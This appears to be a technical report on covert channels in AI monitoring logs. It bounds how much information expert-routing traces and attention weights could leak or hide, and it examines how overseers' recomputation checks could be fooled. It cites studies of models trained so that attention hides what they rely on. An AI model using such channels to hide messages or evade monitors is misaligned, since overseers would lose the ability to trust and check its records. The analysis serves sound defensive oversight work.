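The first two rows of the matrix dropped out because neither outsider sees the routing trace or the attention summaries. A single setting can change this for routing. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* describes an option in the serving program vLLM that attaches the expert selections to every response so that developers can use them in training. For a model with 40 mixture-of-experts layers that uses 22 experts per token, a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer would come with 132,000 expert numbers. If the hospital's software saved whole responses to the log, the contractor would get an R in the first row. Information would then leak without any dishonesty, since Nuriyev and Kulp were able to recover most of a text from such traces. Attention summaries are less likely to leak this way because optimised serving code does not return the attention weights.

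Routing can also leak information to someone who already has the text. Kemmerer's method assumes a machine that runs one process at a time, but an AI server processes several requests in a batch, and the batch is itself a shared resource. In some mixture-of-experts designs, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) showed that other requests can fill up an expert and change which experts process a token. In the standard scheme, experts fill up in batch order, so requests near the end are the most exposed, but even the first request can be affected if each token uses several experts. Suppose an auditor may read one patient's conversation but no others. The routing trace for that conversation would depend partly on other patients' conversations, so the auditor could learn something from it that isn't in the text. Designs without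 a limit on tokens per expert avoid this particular problem.

The record can also reflect what else the server was doing. When vLLM reuses earlier work from its cache, it records −1 instead of the expert numbers for those positions. If it interrupts a request and resumes it later, it drops the selections recorded up to that point. An auditor who reran the model on the text could not predict these gaps, because they depend on the server's earlier work and current load. Dishonest serving software can alter every row directly, so it would not need these effects.

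### Several small channels together

A sender and receiver can use several variables as a group and synchronise only once for all of them. Gligor calls such channels aggregated, and estimates the total rate of parallel channels by adding up their rates. The official criteria of the time did not require analysts to consider aggregation, but the guide says they should when assessing the threat to a system in use. Aggregation matters for an agent because a single log entry contains the tool's name, the time and any error, already matched up for the receiver. If the agent can choose among five tools and decide whether the call fails, the entry can take $5 \times 2 = 10$ forms, so it can carry at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, with 2.32 bits from the tool and one from the error.

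Adding upper bounds like this is safe, though the total may be too high. For example, someone who expects exactly ten calls and counts nine knows that one is missing, so the rows for the number of calls and the omitted call largely repeat each other.

Adding measured leaks is not safe, because the total may be too low. Suppose an agent makes two searches and chooses between two tools each time. Looked at separately, each choice is as random as a coin flip. But the two choices match whenever the answer to a confidential yes-or-no question is yes, and differ whenever it is no. If $S$ is the answer, $X$ the first choice and $Y$ the second, and both answers are equally likely, then

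$$I(S;X) = I(S;Y) = 0, \qquad I(S;X,Y) = 1.$$

An analyst who tested each choice separately would report no leak, even though the log reveals the answer completely. Measurements must therefore cover combinations of signals as well as single rows.

### The AgenticOS list

One way to check a matrix is to compare it with someone else's list. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which agents can act only through a narrow set of approved requests. The design is conceptual and has not been tested in experiments, but it assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent. They accept that they cannot eliminate covert channels completely and list four kinds that would remain: the timing of requests, the size of outputs, the presence or absence of a request, and the choice of content from several legitimate versions.

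All four have counterparts in the agent's matrix. Timing corresponds to call times and size to output length. Presence covers the omitted call and, loosely, the tool name, since choosing one of five tools means that one request is present and four are absent. Content selection covers the arguments, and it could also cover call order, because the paper includes the choice of ordering here. The paper has no separate category for the number of calls, although its threat model mentions call frequency.

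The list reasonably omits expert selections and attention summaries, because it covers an agent's effects on the outside world rather than the server's records about the model. The omission of error states is harder to justify. AgenticOS would log the outcome of its policy check for every request, and an agent could influence that outcome by making a request that the system will predictably refuse. Error states should therefore have their own row, although their importance depends on who may read the log.

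### Variables that nobody thought of

Kemmerer acknowledged that the matrix does not guarantee that the analyst has found every channel. It cannot include a variable that nobody thought of, and the ten rows above omit some variables. For example, none of them covers the identifier that OpenTelemetry's log has for each call, typically a string of random-looking characters. Another candidate for a row is the number of input tokens that came from the server's cache, which has a field in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. That number depends on what the server processed earlier, possibly for another user.

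Both of these are part of the monitoring record itself, which is easy to overlook. Gligor describes the same problem in Honeywell's SCOMP system, where much of the code had no counterpart in the formal specification. This included code for monitoring, auditing and debugging, which people considered irrelevant to security even though its variables could provide storage channels.

Lists are also incomplete when analysts work from documentation. Gligor compares a matrix for three Secure Xenix variables, based on the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. For an agent, this means starting from real log records and the code that writes them, and giving every field a row in the matrix. This can be slow. Applying one thorough method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years.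 It also covers only the software around the model, because the weights contain no readable statements to analyze.

A second analyst who builds the matrix independently may notice what the first one missed. Gligor's guide rejects undocumented methods because evaluators must be able to repeat the search on test cases they choose. The hospital can also find missing rows by swapping one patient's file for another's (the noninterference test) and comparing the complete raw records, including fields not on the list.

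A limit on the total information an agent can send offers some protection against channels that nobody has listed. Metere's paper describes a monitor, made by Metere's company, that estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry and counts them against a budget for each destination. Metere argues that this also limits encodings that nobody anticipated, but that is true only if the estimates are not too low and the data passes through the monitor. The check on outgoing text, for instance, does not inspect the metadata attached to a message, so an operator still has to know which paths exist before a budget can cover them.

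## Bounding what expert routing can carry

Expert selections were left out of the hospital's matrix because neither outsider could see them, but a single logging option can put them back. The analyst then needs an upper limit on how much information a routing trace could carry. For gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights OpenAI has published, counting every possible selection gives a limit of about 363 bits per token. Because the text determines the routing, the limit falls to 17.6 bits, and it falls to zero for an overseer who has the text and can recompute the trace exactly. But recomputation is often inexact, and an overseer who allows for small differences may let dishonest serving software hide nearly 14 bits per token.

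### What routing normally reflects

Recent studies mostly find that experts do not each specialise in one subject, such as medicine or law. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features that people can often interpret. For each expert in one late layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one group. On average the features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 if the grouping were random. So each expert has some common themes but handles a mixture of largely unrelated material. The training penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts may contribute to this, because when a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes tokens on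 the same subject towards different experts.

The router multiplies a token's internal representation by a fixed table of numbers, so tokens with similar representations get similar experts (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, 2026). In the first layers the representation depends mainly on the token, and later layers mix in more of the context. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday context and a coding context, gpt-oss-20b used many of the same experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak (*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, 2026) saw the same effect in a much smaller research model, where 86% of the experts for "bank" differed between a muddy river bank and a central bank.

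*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a loose progression through the layers, from word forms through syntax and subject knowledge to formatting. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines which neurons within the experts different kinds of text use. In the OLMoE model, the overlap in neurons between subject areas rose from 24% to 48% when only tokens found in all the areas were compared. Shared vocabulary therefore explains part of the overlap, but the same token still used different neurons in different subject areas.

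A trace thus reflects both the word and its surroundings, in a form that people can't easily read. Lasy and colleagues wrote a description of each expert and tested how well a language model could predict the routing from it. Their descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens that each expert usually handles. Even the better descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained, so an overseer can't treat a selection as suspicious just because nobody can explain it. Similar traces don't prove similar content either, since Wang and colleagues found that a model reading unrelated prompts can use nearly identical experts in its deeper layers.

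### Routing as a warning signal

An overseer can use routing without understanding any single expert. Lv and colleagues built a detector of harmful requests that uses each expert's share of a layer's work, plus a few measures of how widely that work is spread across experts. To train and test it, they made harmless prompts by replacing the harmful words in harmful prompts while keeping the same structure. The detector's success rate on gpt-oss-20b ranged from 93% to nearly 100%, depending on the prompt set and hardware.

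Cruder summaries of routing show much less. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) reports that it took 151 of the model's 256 combinations of layer and expert to account for 80% of the routing on harmless prompts, and 154 on harmful prompts. These counts are compatible with the detector's results because they measure only how widely routing is spread across experts, while the detector also uses which experts are chosen. They suggest that an overseer who keeps only a summary of routing should check that it still contains the warning signal.

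The same totals can reveal information that the policy protects. Lv and colleagues tried to recover medical details from the totals for prompts based on synthetic clinical notes. They recovered no exact names, dates or other sensitive fields. But given one prompt about cancer and one about something else, their classifier ranked the cancer prompt higher about 73% of the time, and 75% of the time when tested on an entire group of prompts kept out of training. For severe illness, the figure fell from 77% to 45% in the held-out test, which is no better than guessing. If the hospital sent these totals to someone who isn't allowed to learn diagnoses, it could leak partial information about a diagnosis.

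### From 363 bits per token to 17.6

gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and every layer uses four experts per token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four from 32, so one layer's selection can carry at most 15.1 bits. For all the layers together,

$$24 \times \log_2\binom{32}{4} = 24 \times \log_2 35{,}960 \approx 363 \text{ bits per token.}$$

Nuriyev and Kulp give this figure and call it extremely loose. It ignores the order of the experts in each selection. If the log lists the four experts in an order that the serving software can choose, each layer has 24 times as many possible entries, and the limit rises by 110 bits to 473. Sorting the expert numbers before storing them removes this extra capacity.

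Some sets of experts are much more common than others, which lowers the entropy. Nuriyev and Kulp counted how often each set occurred in each layer and added up the 24 entropies. The total was 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer, which is the same uncertainty as an even choice among about 380 sets. This total is too high for ordinary text because it ignores the connections between layers, such as the strong dependence among selections in the first seven. But their sample was web pages, and unusual text might use the experts more evenly, so 206 bits is not a firm limit for a sender who can choose the text.

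A much lower limit follows from the fact that the text determines the trace. Let $X_t$ be the token at position $t$, $X_{<t}$ everything before it, and $R_t$ the routing for that token. Someone who knows the earlier text is uncertain about the new routing only because they don't know the new token. gpt-oss-20b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so

$$H(R_t \mid X_{<t}) \le H(X_t \mid X_{<t}) \le \log_2 201{,}088 \approx 17.6 \text{ bits.}$$

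For a reader who has none of the text, the routing for one token may carry more than 17.6 bits, because it also depends on the context. If the model routes "bank" to experts associated with rivers, for instance, the reader learns something about the words before it. But that extra information concerns tokens whose own routing is also in the trace. Over a whole text of $T$ tokens, the trace can't reveal more than the text contains, at most $17.6\,T$ bits.

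Ordinary text contains far less than 17.6 bits per token, because the next word is usually fairly predictable. For a small language model that Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues trained for *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the average uncertainty about the next token was about 3.7 bits, equivalent to a choice among 12.9 equally likely tokens. The model's vocabulary differs from gpt-oss-20b's, so the number is only a rough guide. A sender could get close to 17.6 bits only by choosing tokens almost at random, which would produce gibberish.

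If the hospital's contractor received traces without the text, all of these limits would be too high to rule out a leak. The trace of a 500-token answer could carry up to 8,800 bits, and identifying one of four diagnoses takes only two bits. If an overseer already has the text and can recompute the trace exactly, the trace can carry no additional information. The same is true of any signal that the text determines.

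Totals have a limit of their own. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, each of the 32 counts in a layer lies between 0 and $T$, and the last count follows from the others because together they add up to $4T$. The totals for all 24 layers can therefore carry at most

$$24 \times 31 \times \log_2(T+1) \text{ bits.}$$

This comes to about 4,950 bits for 100 tokens, or 50 per token, and about 7,400 bits for 1,000 tokens, or 7.4 per token. At 3.7 bits per token, ordinary text would fit within either limit, so counting alone can't show that totals protect prompts of either length. Lv and colleagues failed to reconstruct prompts in their experiments, but a better method might succeed. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the limit drops to about one bit per token, so totals for ordinary text of that length would have to lose most of the detail.

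### Recovering text from the trace

A high limit doesn't prove that anyone can read the information, so Nuriyev and Kulp tested this by training a decoder on traces from gpt-oss-20b. They ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, in passages of 32 tokens, and recorded which experts each layer selected for every token. The decoder receives each layer's selection as a list of 32 yes-or-no values, one per expert, four of which are yes. A small network processes each layer's list, and a transformer (the type of network that language models use) combines the results for the whole passage and predicts all its tokens together.

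The recovery rate of 91.2% comes from a test on another 10 million tokens. The correct token was among the decoder's ten best guesses for 94.8% of them. The recovery rate for single tokens was 63.1%, so the neighbouring tokens added 28.1 percentage points. Accuracy also rose with the amount of training data, which suggests that more data could improve recovery further.

An error rate of 8.8% also limits how much the trace can have left hidden. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the average uncertainty that remains about each token is at most

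$$h(0.088) + 0.088 \times 17.6 \approx 2.0 \text{ bits,}$$

where $h(0.088) \approx 0.43$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The first term covers the uncertainty about whether the decoder's guess is right, and the second covers which token is correct if it is wrong. The true figure may be lower, since a wrong guess rarely leaves the whole vocabulary open.

Nuriyev and Kulp tested how well recovery survives errors in the trace by replacing a fraction of the recorded experts with random ones. Recovery fell as the fraction grew, but noise did not eliminate it. The bounds help explain why. The trace records 96 expert selections for a token that needs at most 17.6 bits, so it contains a lot of redundancy, and a decoder can use the undamaged selections and the neighbouring tokens to fill the gaps. Scrambling a few entries before sharing a trace may therefore not protect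 the text.

The experiment used short passages, all 24 layers, and a decoder trained on traces from the same model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another, and they expect longer texts to be harder to decode. If a model's weights are public, the need for training data offers little protection, because anyone can run the model on known text and collect matching traces. The hospital's contractor could do this without seeing a patient's file.

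### How a small sample hides entropy

Adding the entropies of separate layers overstates the total, so an analyst may prefer to measure the entropy of the whole trace directly, but the results can be badly misleading. Gu and colleagues took this approach for models with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, recording only the top-ranked expert in each layer. They called the sequence of 24 experts a path, which could carry up to $24 \times \log_2 16 = 96$ bits. They measured 22.20 bits in a standard model and 21.14 bits in their own design, in which each group of four neighbouring layers shares a router.

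These figures seem to show that routing uses less than a quarter of its capacity. But they come from 7.18 million tokens, and the method estimates each path's probability by its share of the sample. If every token had taken a different path, each path would have had a share of one in 7.18 million, and the estimate would have been

$$\log_2 7{,}180{,}000 \approx 22.8 \text{ bits.}$$

No sample of this size can give a higher estimate, even if the true entropy is 96 bits. The standard model came close to this limit, with 6.26 million different paths among the 7.18 million tokens, so its estimate of 22.20 bits mostly reflects the sample size. Ten times as many tokens would raise the limit by only 3.3 bits.

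The comparison between the two designs is still some evidence that sharing routers makes paths less varied, because both samples were the same size. The conclusion that sharing halves the effective number of paths is less secure, because the ceiling lowers the estimate more for the more varied model, so the real difference could be larger. The tokens used a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, as any sample of 7.18 million tokens would.

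This error makes the estimate too low, which is dangerous for someone who wants an upper limit on leakage. Nuriyev and Kulp's measurement of 206 bits is much less prone to it. Each layer has only 35,960 possible sets of experts, so a sample of many millions of tokens can cover the common ones well.

Gu and colleagues also ran an experiment that limits how much information routing can carry, without relying on an estimate. Early in training, they picked out the most frequent paths and restricted the model to them from then on. With 500 paths, it scored an average of 48.86% on standard tests, against 48.71% with no restriction. With ten paths, it scored 46.22%. A record of which of 500 paths a token took can't carry more than $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits, whatever the text. The model had only 0.9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that a large one would perform as well under the same restriction.

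### When two programs disagree about the routing

An overseer can recompute the trace to rule out a hidden message in it, but only if an honest record matches the recomputation. Cankaya's exact matches depended on using the same software and settings. An overseer who runs a different program will usually get a slightly different trace from the same weights and text.

*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts selected in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat when it ran in a training program (Hugging Face Transformers) and in a serving program (vLLM). The model has 24 layers and, in the recorded routing, selects four experts per token. Across 6,000 positions, the selections differed in an average of 3.69 layers and matched in every layer at only 8.0% of positions. Similarly, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning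 Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer when a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran in another pair of programs.

The disagreements begin when the experts ranked fourth and fifth have almost equal scores and rounding swaps them. The layer then produces a different output, which feeds into all the later layers and can change their selections too. An overseer who required a perfect match between two such programs would reject nearly every honest answer. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the two programs agreed completely on the preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens.

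Suppose the overseer instead accepts a record if it differs from the recomputed trace in no more than four layers. Assume also that each layer has only one acceptable alternative, with the fifth-ranked expert in place of the fourth. The number of patterns that would pass for a single token is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{24}{j} = 1 + 24 + 276 + 2{,}024 + 10{,}626 = 12{,}951,$$

which gives $\log_2 12{,}951 \approx 13.7$ bits. The calculation applies equally to gpt-oss-20b, which also has 24 layers. The room for a message grows quickly with the tolerance:

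| Differing layers allowed | Patterns that pass, per token | Most the record can carry, per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 25 | 4.6 bits |
| 2 | 301 | 8.2 bits |
| 4 | 12,951 | 13.7 bits |
| 6 | 190,051 | 17.5 bits |

At 13.7 bits per token, a 512-bit encryption key would fit into the trace of 38 tokens. A tolerance of four layers might not be enough to accept honest records, because the average disagreement was 3.69 layers and many positions were above it. A tolerance of six would let the record carry about as many bits as the choice of the token itself. These figures assume one alternative per layer. If the overseer counted only how many layers differed and accepted any set of four experts in those layers, a tolerance of four would allow about 74 bits per token on gpt-oss-20b.

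Checking the average number of differing layers wouldn't solve the problem, because a dishonest record could match the honest average of 3.69 and still carry up to 14.9 bits per token with one alternative per layer. These figures are all upper limits. A receiver who recomputed the trace with a third program would get less, because honest disagreements would be mixed in with the message.

Only the serving software could use this freedom, by choosing among the patterns that the overseer will accept. The model's forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far into the next token, produces one trace for a given text and a given way of doing the arithmetic. The model could write text that leads to many near-ties, but it couldn't control how a particular program's rounding would break them. Even if the software doesn't manipulate the trace, batch size can affect rounding, so a reader who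 recomputes the trace might learn a little about how busy the server was.

### Near-ties and routing replay

A better check would accept a difference only where the overseer's own calculation shows a near-tie. Suppose that, for some token, the fourth and fifth experts have almost equal scores in only two of the 24 layers. The record could then take at most four forms, so it could carry at most two bits instead of 13.7. In general, $m$ near-ties with one alternative each allow at most $m$ bits. The overseer can calculate this limit for each token and add up the limits over an answer.

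It is hard to decide what counts as a near-tie. Yu and colleagues counted the disagreements in which the gap between the fourth and fifth experts was more than 0.001, and found seven or more at some positions. One likely reason is that an early swap changes the input to later layers, where disagreements may then have wide gaps. A strict threshold would therefore reject honest records, but loosening it would bring back much of the freedom that the check is meant to remove.

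Routing replay, a technique from model training, might help. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model's weights, and routing differences between the two can make training collapse. Ma and colleagues recorded the experts that the first program selected and made the second use the same ones. This roughly halved a standard measure of the difference between the two programs' probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. The measure was 0.00064 for a comparable model without experts, so replay removed most of the extra disagreement that routing had caused.

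An overseer could use replay to check one layer at a time. The overseer's program would follow the recorded experts up to a given layer, compute the router's scores there, and accept the recorded selection only if it matched the top four or differed only where scores were nearly tied. It would then continue with the recorded experts, so an honest swap in an early layer wouldn't cause false alarms in later layers. This should allow a much stricter threshold, but neither Ma and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested this check. Someone would first have to measure how often honest records fail it.

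Without that comparison, replay does not verify the record, because a program that follows the recorded experts will accept any valid selection. The channel can then carry the full 363 bits per token again. In training, a false record could also direct the update to experts that did not help produce the answer. Dishonest serving software could use this to influence the model's weights as well as to send a message.

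Replay also creates more copies of the trace. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a system for training large models, puts the record at about 60 megabytes for a 32,000-token text in a model with 60 layers that uses eight experts per token. The system stores each expert number in 32 bits, although five would be enough to distinguish 32 experts. The spare bits could carry data too, so a program that reads these records should reject any number that doesn't belong to a real expert. Replay is optional in Miles and was not used in the training run of a 744-billion-parameter model that the report describes.

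The cleanest solution would be for different programs to produce identical results, which would bring the limit back to zero. As of September 2026, RadixArk offered this for only two small Qwen3 models, neither of them a mixture of experts, and it slowed answer generation. An overseer who wants to recompute expert routing exactly will therefore usually have to reproduce the provider's setup, and the provider will have to record its settings for each answer.

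## Bounding what attention patterns can carry

An expert is either selected or not, so an analyst can count the possible routing traces. Attention weights are fractions, so the number of possible attention patterns depends on how precisely the log records them. A single share of attention, logged to two decimal places, can carry at most 6.7 bits. A log of every weight in a large model could carry hundreds of thousands of bits per token if nobody checked it. Attention is also hard to interpret, because very different weights can produce the same output, and a passage can receive a lot of weight without affecting the answer.

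### Different weights, same output

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The scores behind the attention weights come from comparing the current token's query with the key of every token so far. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Suppose an attention head reads three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 2. Weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 also give 2, although the second token now has the smallest weight instead of the largest. Nobody could tell from the output which weights the head had used.

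Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out how much room there is for such changes. Put the values into a table $T$ with one row per token. A change $\delta$ to the weights leaves the output the same if $\delta T = 0$, and the set of all such changes is the null space of $T$. Let $d_s$ be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the number of entries in each value. At most $d_v$ rows of the table can be independent of one another, so

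$$\dim(\text{null space}) \ge d_s - d_v.$$

For 2,048 tokens and a head with 128-number values, the weights could change in at least $2{,}048 - 128 = 1{,}920$ independent directions without affecting the head's output. Requiring the weights to sum to one leaves at least 1,919. The conversion from scores makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. Infinitely many patterns therefore give the same output. If the text has no more than 128 tokens, this calculation guarantees no such freedom, and the output may determine the weights.

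### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the pattern that has no effect. They call the remainder effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{(projection of } A \text{ onto the null space)}.$$

In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers still give an output of 2, but they add up to 0.86 instead of 1, and in other cases some may be negative. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, use a slightly different projection whose weights sum to 1. It turns both patterns in the example into three weights of one third.

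In BERT, an older language model that uses 64-number values, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens. Beyond that, the correlation between them fell as the text got longer. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's middle layers put a lot of attention on a marker that separates sentences. This peak disappeared from the effective attention, so it had not affected the output. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, also found that raw and effective attention lead to different interpretations of BERT, and they recommend using effective attention.

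Logging effective attention would also make the record smaller. For a text of 2,048 tokens, someone who has the table of values needs only 128 numbers to specify effective attention, so the log would have far less room for hidden information.

### Which patterns a head can reach

The null-space argument takes the attention weights as given. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that a head can't produce most of the alternative patterns, because it computes its scores by multiplying short queries by short keys, which limits the possible combinations of scores. They constructed 1,000 alternative patterns for each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and every alternative needed scores too varied for a head with 64-number keys to produce.

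For a rough estimate, suppose the keys stay fixed and only the current token's query can vary. If the query has 128 numbers, the scores for 2,048 tokens can vary in at most 128 directions. The output also has 128 numbers, so keeping it unchanged normally leaves no freedom to vary the query. There may be special cases, or a very different query may give the same output, and letting the keys change adds more freedom. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that the scores themselves need not be unique, but concluded more cautiously that shorter keys make it harder to find alternative final weights.

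None of this lets the running model choose its attention pattern, because a given text produces one query and one pattern at each head. The serving software, however, can record weights that no query would produce. If an overseer checked only that the recorded weights reproduced the head's output, the software could use all 1,919 directions to hide a message. Comparing the weights themselves with an exact recomputation prevents this.

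### The bound depends on the log

Overseers rarely keep the full pattern. They might log a single share, such as the focus score that Kawasaki and Lee used, which compares the attention on the user's instruction with the attention on the data. Rounded to two decimals, a share has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so it carries at most

$$\log_2 101 \approx 6.7 \text{ bits}.$$

The bound for a full set of weights is much higher. Suppose a head spreads its attention over 2,048 tokens and the log records each weight to two decimals. If the rounded weights still add up to one, there are $\binom{2147}{100}$ ways to distribute the 100 hundredths among the tokens, so the list of weights can carry at most about 579 bits. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would have 1,024 such lists for every token.

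| What the log keeps | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a share is above a threshold | 2 | 1 bit |
| One share, in ten bands | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| One share, to two decimals | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| One share, to three decimals | 1,001 | 10.0 bits |
| All weights of one head over 2,048 tokens, to two decimals | about $10^{174}$ | 579 bits |
| The same for 1,024 heads | about $10^{178{,}000}$ | about 593,000 bits |

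The last two figures apply only to a false record that nobody checks. An accurately recorded pattern can't carry more information than the text that produced it, which holds at most 17.6 bits per token for a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-20b's.

How often the log records a share matters as much as its precision. One two-decimal share for a whole answer can carry at most 6.7 bits. One share per token can carry about 3,300 bits in a 500-token answer, and 77 tokens could carry a 512-bit encryption key. An overseer whose own program rounds slightly differently might accept any share within 0.01 of the recomputed value. Dishonest serving software could then choose among three values for each token, which gives it 1.6 bits per token, or almost 800 bits over the answer.

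Even 6.7 bits is more than enough to identify one of the hospital's four diagnoses. If the contractor received the focus score, the score might leak something about the diagnosis even without any dishonesty. For example, patients with one condition may have longer files, and a longer file may draw more attention away from the instruction. The bound can't show whether this happens, so the hospital would have to compare scores across files.

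### The dispute over attention as explanation

An attention log is useful to an overseer only if it shows something about how the model reached its answer. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, when Jain and Wallace found that they could replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. In the same year, Serrano and Smith set the highest weights to zero and often had to remove many before the prediction changed. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of this history, such results led researchers to move from visualizing attention to disabling parts of the model in experiments.

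Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had proved less than they thought. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the four tests in their reply. In one, they gave every word the same weight. The model did just as well on some tasks, so it didn't need attention there, and swapping its weights on those tasks was no evidence either way. In another test, they transferred the learned weights to a simpler model that processed each word without context. The simpler model performed better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights must have contained useful information about the task.

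Another reply is that the model never produced the substitute weights itself. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, but their own result is harder to answer. They found that training can make a model's real attention map a poor guide to the information it uses. One model, trained to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, gave words that indicate gender 0.08% of its attention, compared with 50.3% in an ordinary version. Both versions were right 96.4% of the time. A model that never saw those words was right only 93.3% of the time, so the model that gave them little attention was evidently still relying on them. People who looked at attention maps of this kind concluded that the models didn't take gender into account.

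Naim and Asher defended attention again in 2024. They found that different patterns leading to similar predictions had nearly the same projection, and that patterns with different projections led to different predictions. This answers part of the original objection, at least for the small, older kinds of model they tested. It doesn't help much with the result from Pruthi and colleagues. A token's value may already contain information from neighbouring tokens when a head reads it, so a head can get the content of one word by attending to another. An overseer who sees no attention on a confidential line therefore can't conclude that the model didn't use it.

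### What attention weights miss in recent models

A large weight may also have little effect because the value vector it multiplies is small or poorly aligned with the attention layer's output. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measured how much each token contributes to that output. The contribution is the product of the attention weight, the size of the value vector relative to the output, and how closely the value vector and output align. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weight alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in contributions.

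Most of the trouble comes from the first token, which often receives a large share of the attention but contributes little. Excluding it from the analysis, the weight explained 44.9% of the variation, and weight and direction together explained 83.4%. The first token does serve a purpose, since the model's predictions got worse when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its value towards zero. They think it cancels out noise from many small weights on other tokens. Either way, heavy attention on the first token doesn't mean its content matters. A focus score avoids this problem as long as neither the instruction nor the data includes that token.

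Combining attention across layers can make it a worse guide to which words affect the answer. Two popular methods, attention rollout and attention flow, follow every route by which information could pass from an early token to the answer. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced individual words in the prompt, measured how the model's preference for the correct answer changed, and compared the results with such scores. Attention flow mostly reflected position, because earlier tokens have many more routes to the answer. In the Qwen3 models, it ranked the words exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has only 28 routes to it, while a token 100 places before that position has about $3 \times 10^{27}$.

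Their own method uses only the strongest single route, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects. That is a decent result, because the effects of two different random replacements for the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. So attention contains information about which words matter, at least when models of up to four billion parameters look up facts in short prompts. But an overseer has to choose the right way to summarize attention, and even a good summary will rank some words wrongly.

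Two other results from 2026 are more worrying for anyone who relies on attention as a warning signal. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed how a robot-control model carries information through its last layers. Afterwards, hiding the object the robot was supposed to handle changed the model's internal state about 55% more than before. The attention maps and the share of attention on the object stayed almost the same, so someone watching only the attention would have missed the change.

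*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that a tampered model could give the user's real request two to three times its usual attention while answering a different one. An overseer would probably take this as a sign of care. Removing that attention did not change these answers, but in normal runs it made the model lose the topic every time.

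### What an ablation test can establish

The removal in Ou's experiment is an ablation, a test that disables part of a model and checks whether the output changes. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the steps for attention. In every head of a layer, the tester sets the weights on one passage to zero and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to one, then recomputes the output. If a head puts 0.5 on the passage and 0.3 and 0.2 on two others, the new weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. As a control, Ou also removed an equal amount of attention from randomly chosen tokens, which left the topic intact in normal runs. This shows that the effect came from the request rather than from disturbing the model in general.

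Ablation can also show which heads affect a model's answer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave a small model prompts that differed in how often two symbols appeared, and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answers. Disabling between one and twelve selected heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift. The selected heads still influenced the answer on counts that the researchers hadn't used to select them.

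The size of a weight poorly predicts what such a test will find. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied a design in which each layer also distributes weights over the outputs of earlier layers. In one part of the model, removing the source with the largest weight had only about a fifth of the effect of removing a source with less than half that weight. Removing another source, which had 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight, had no detectable effect.

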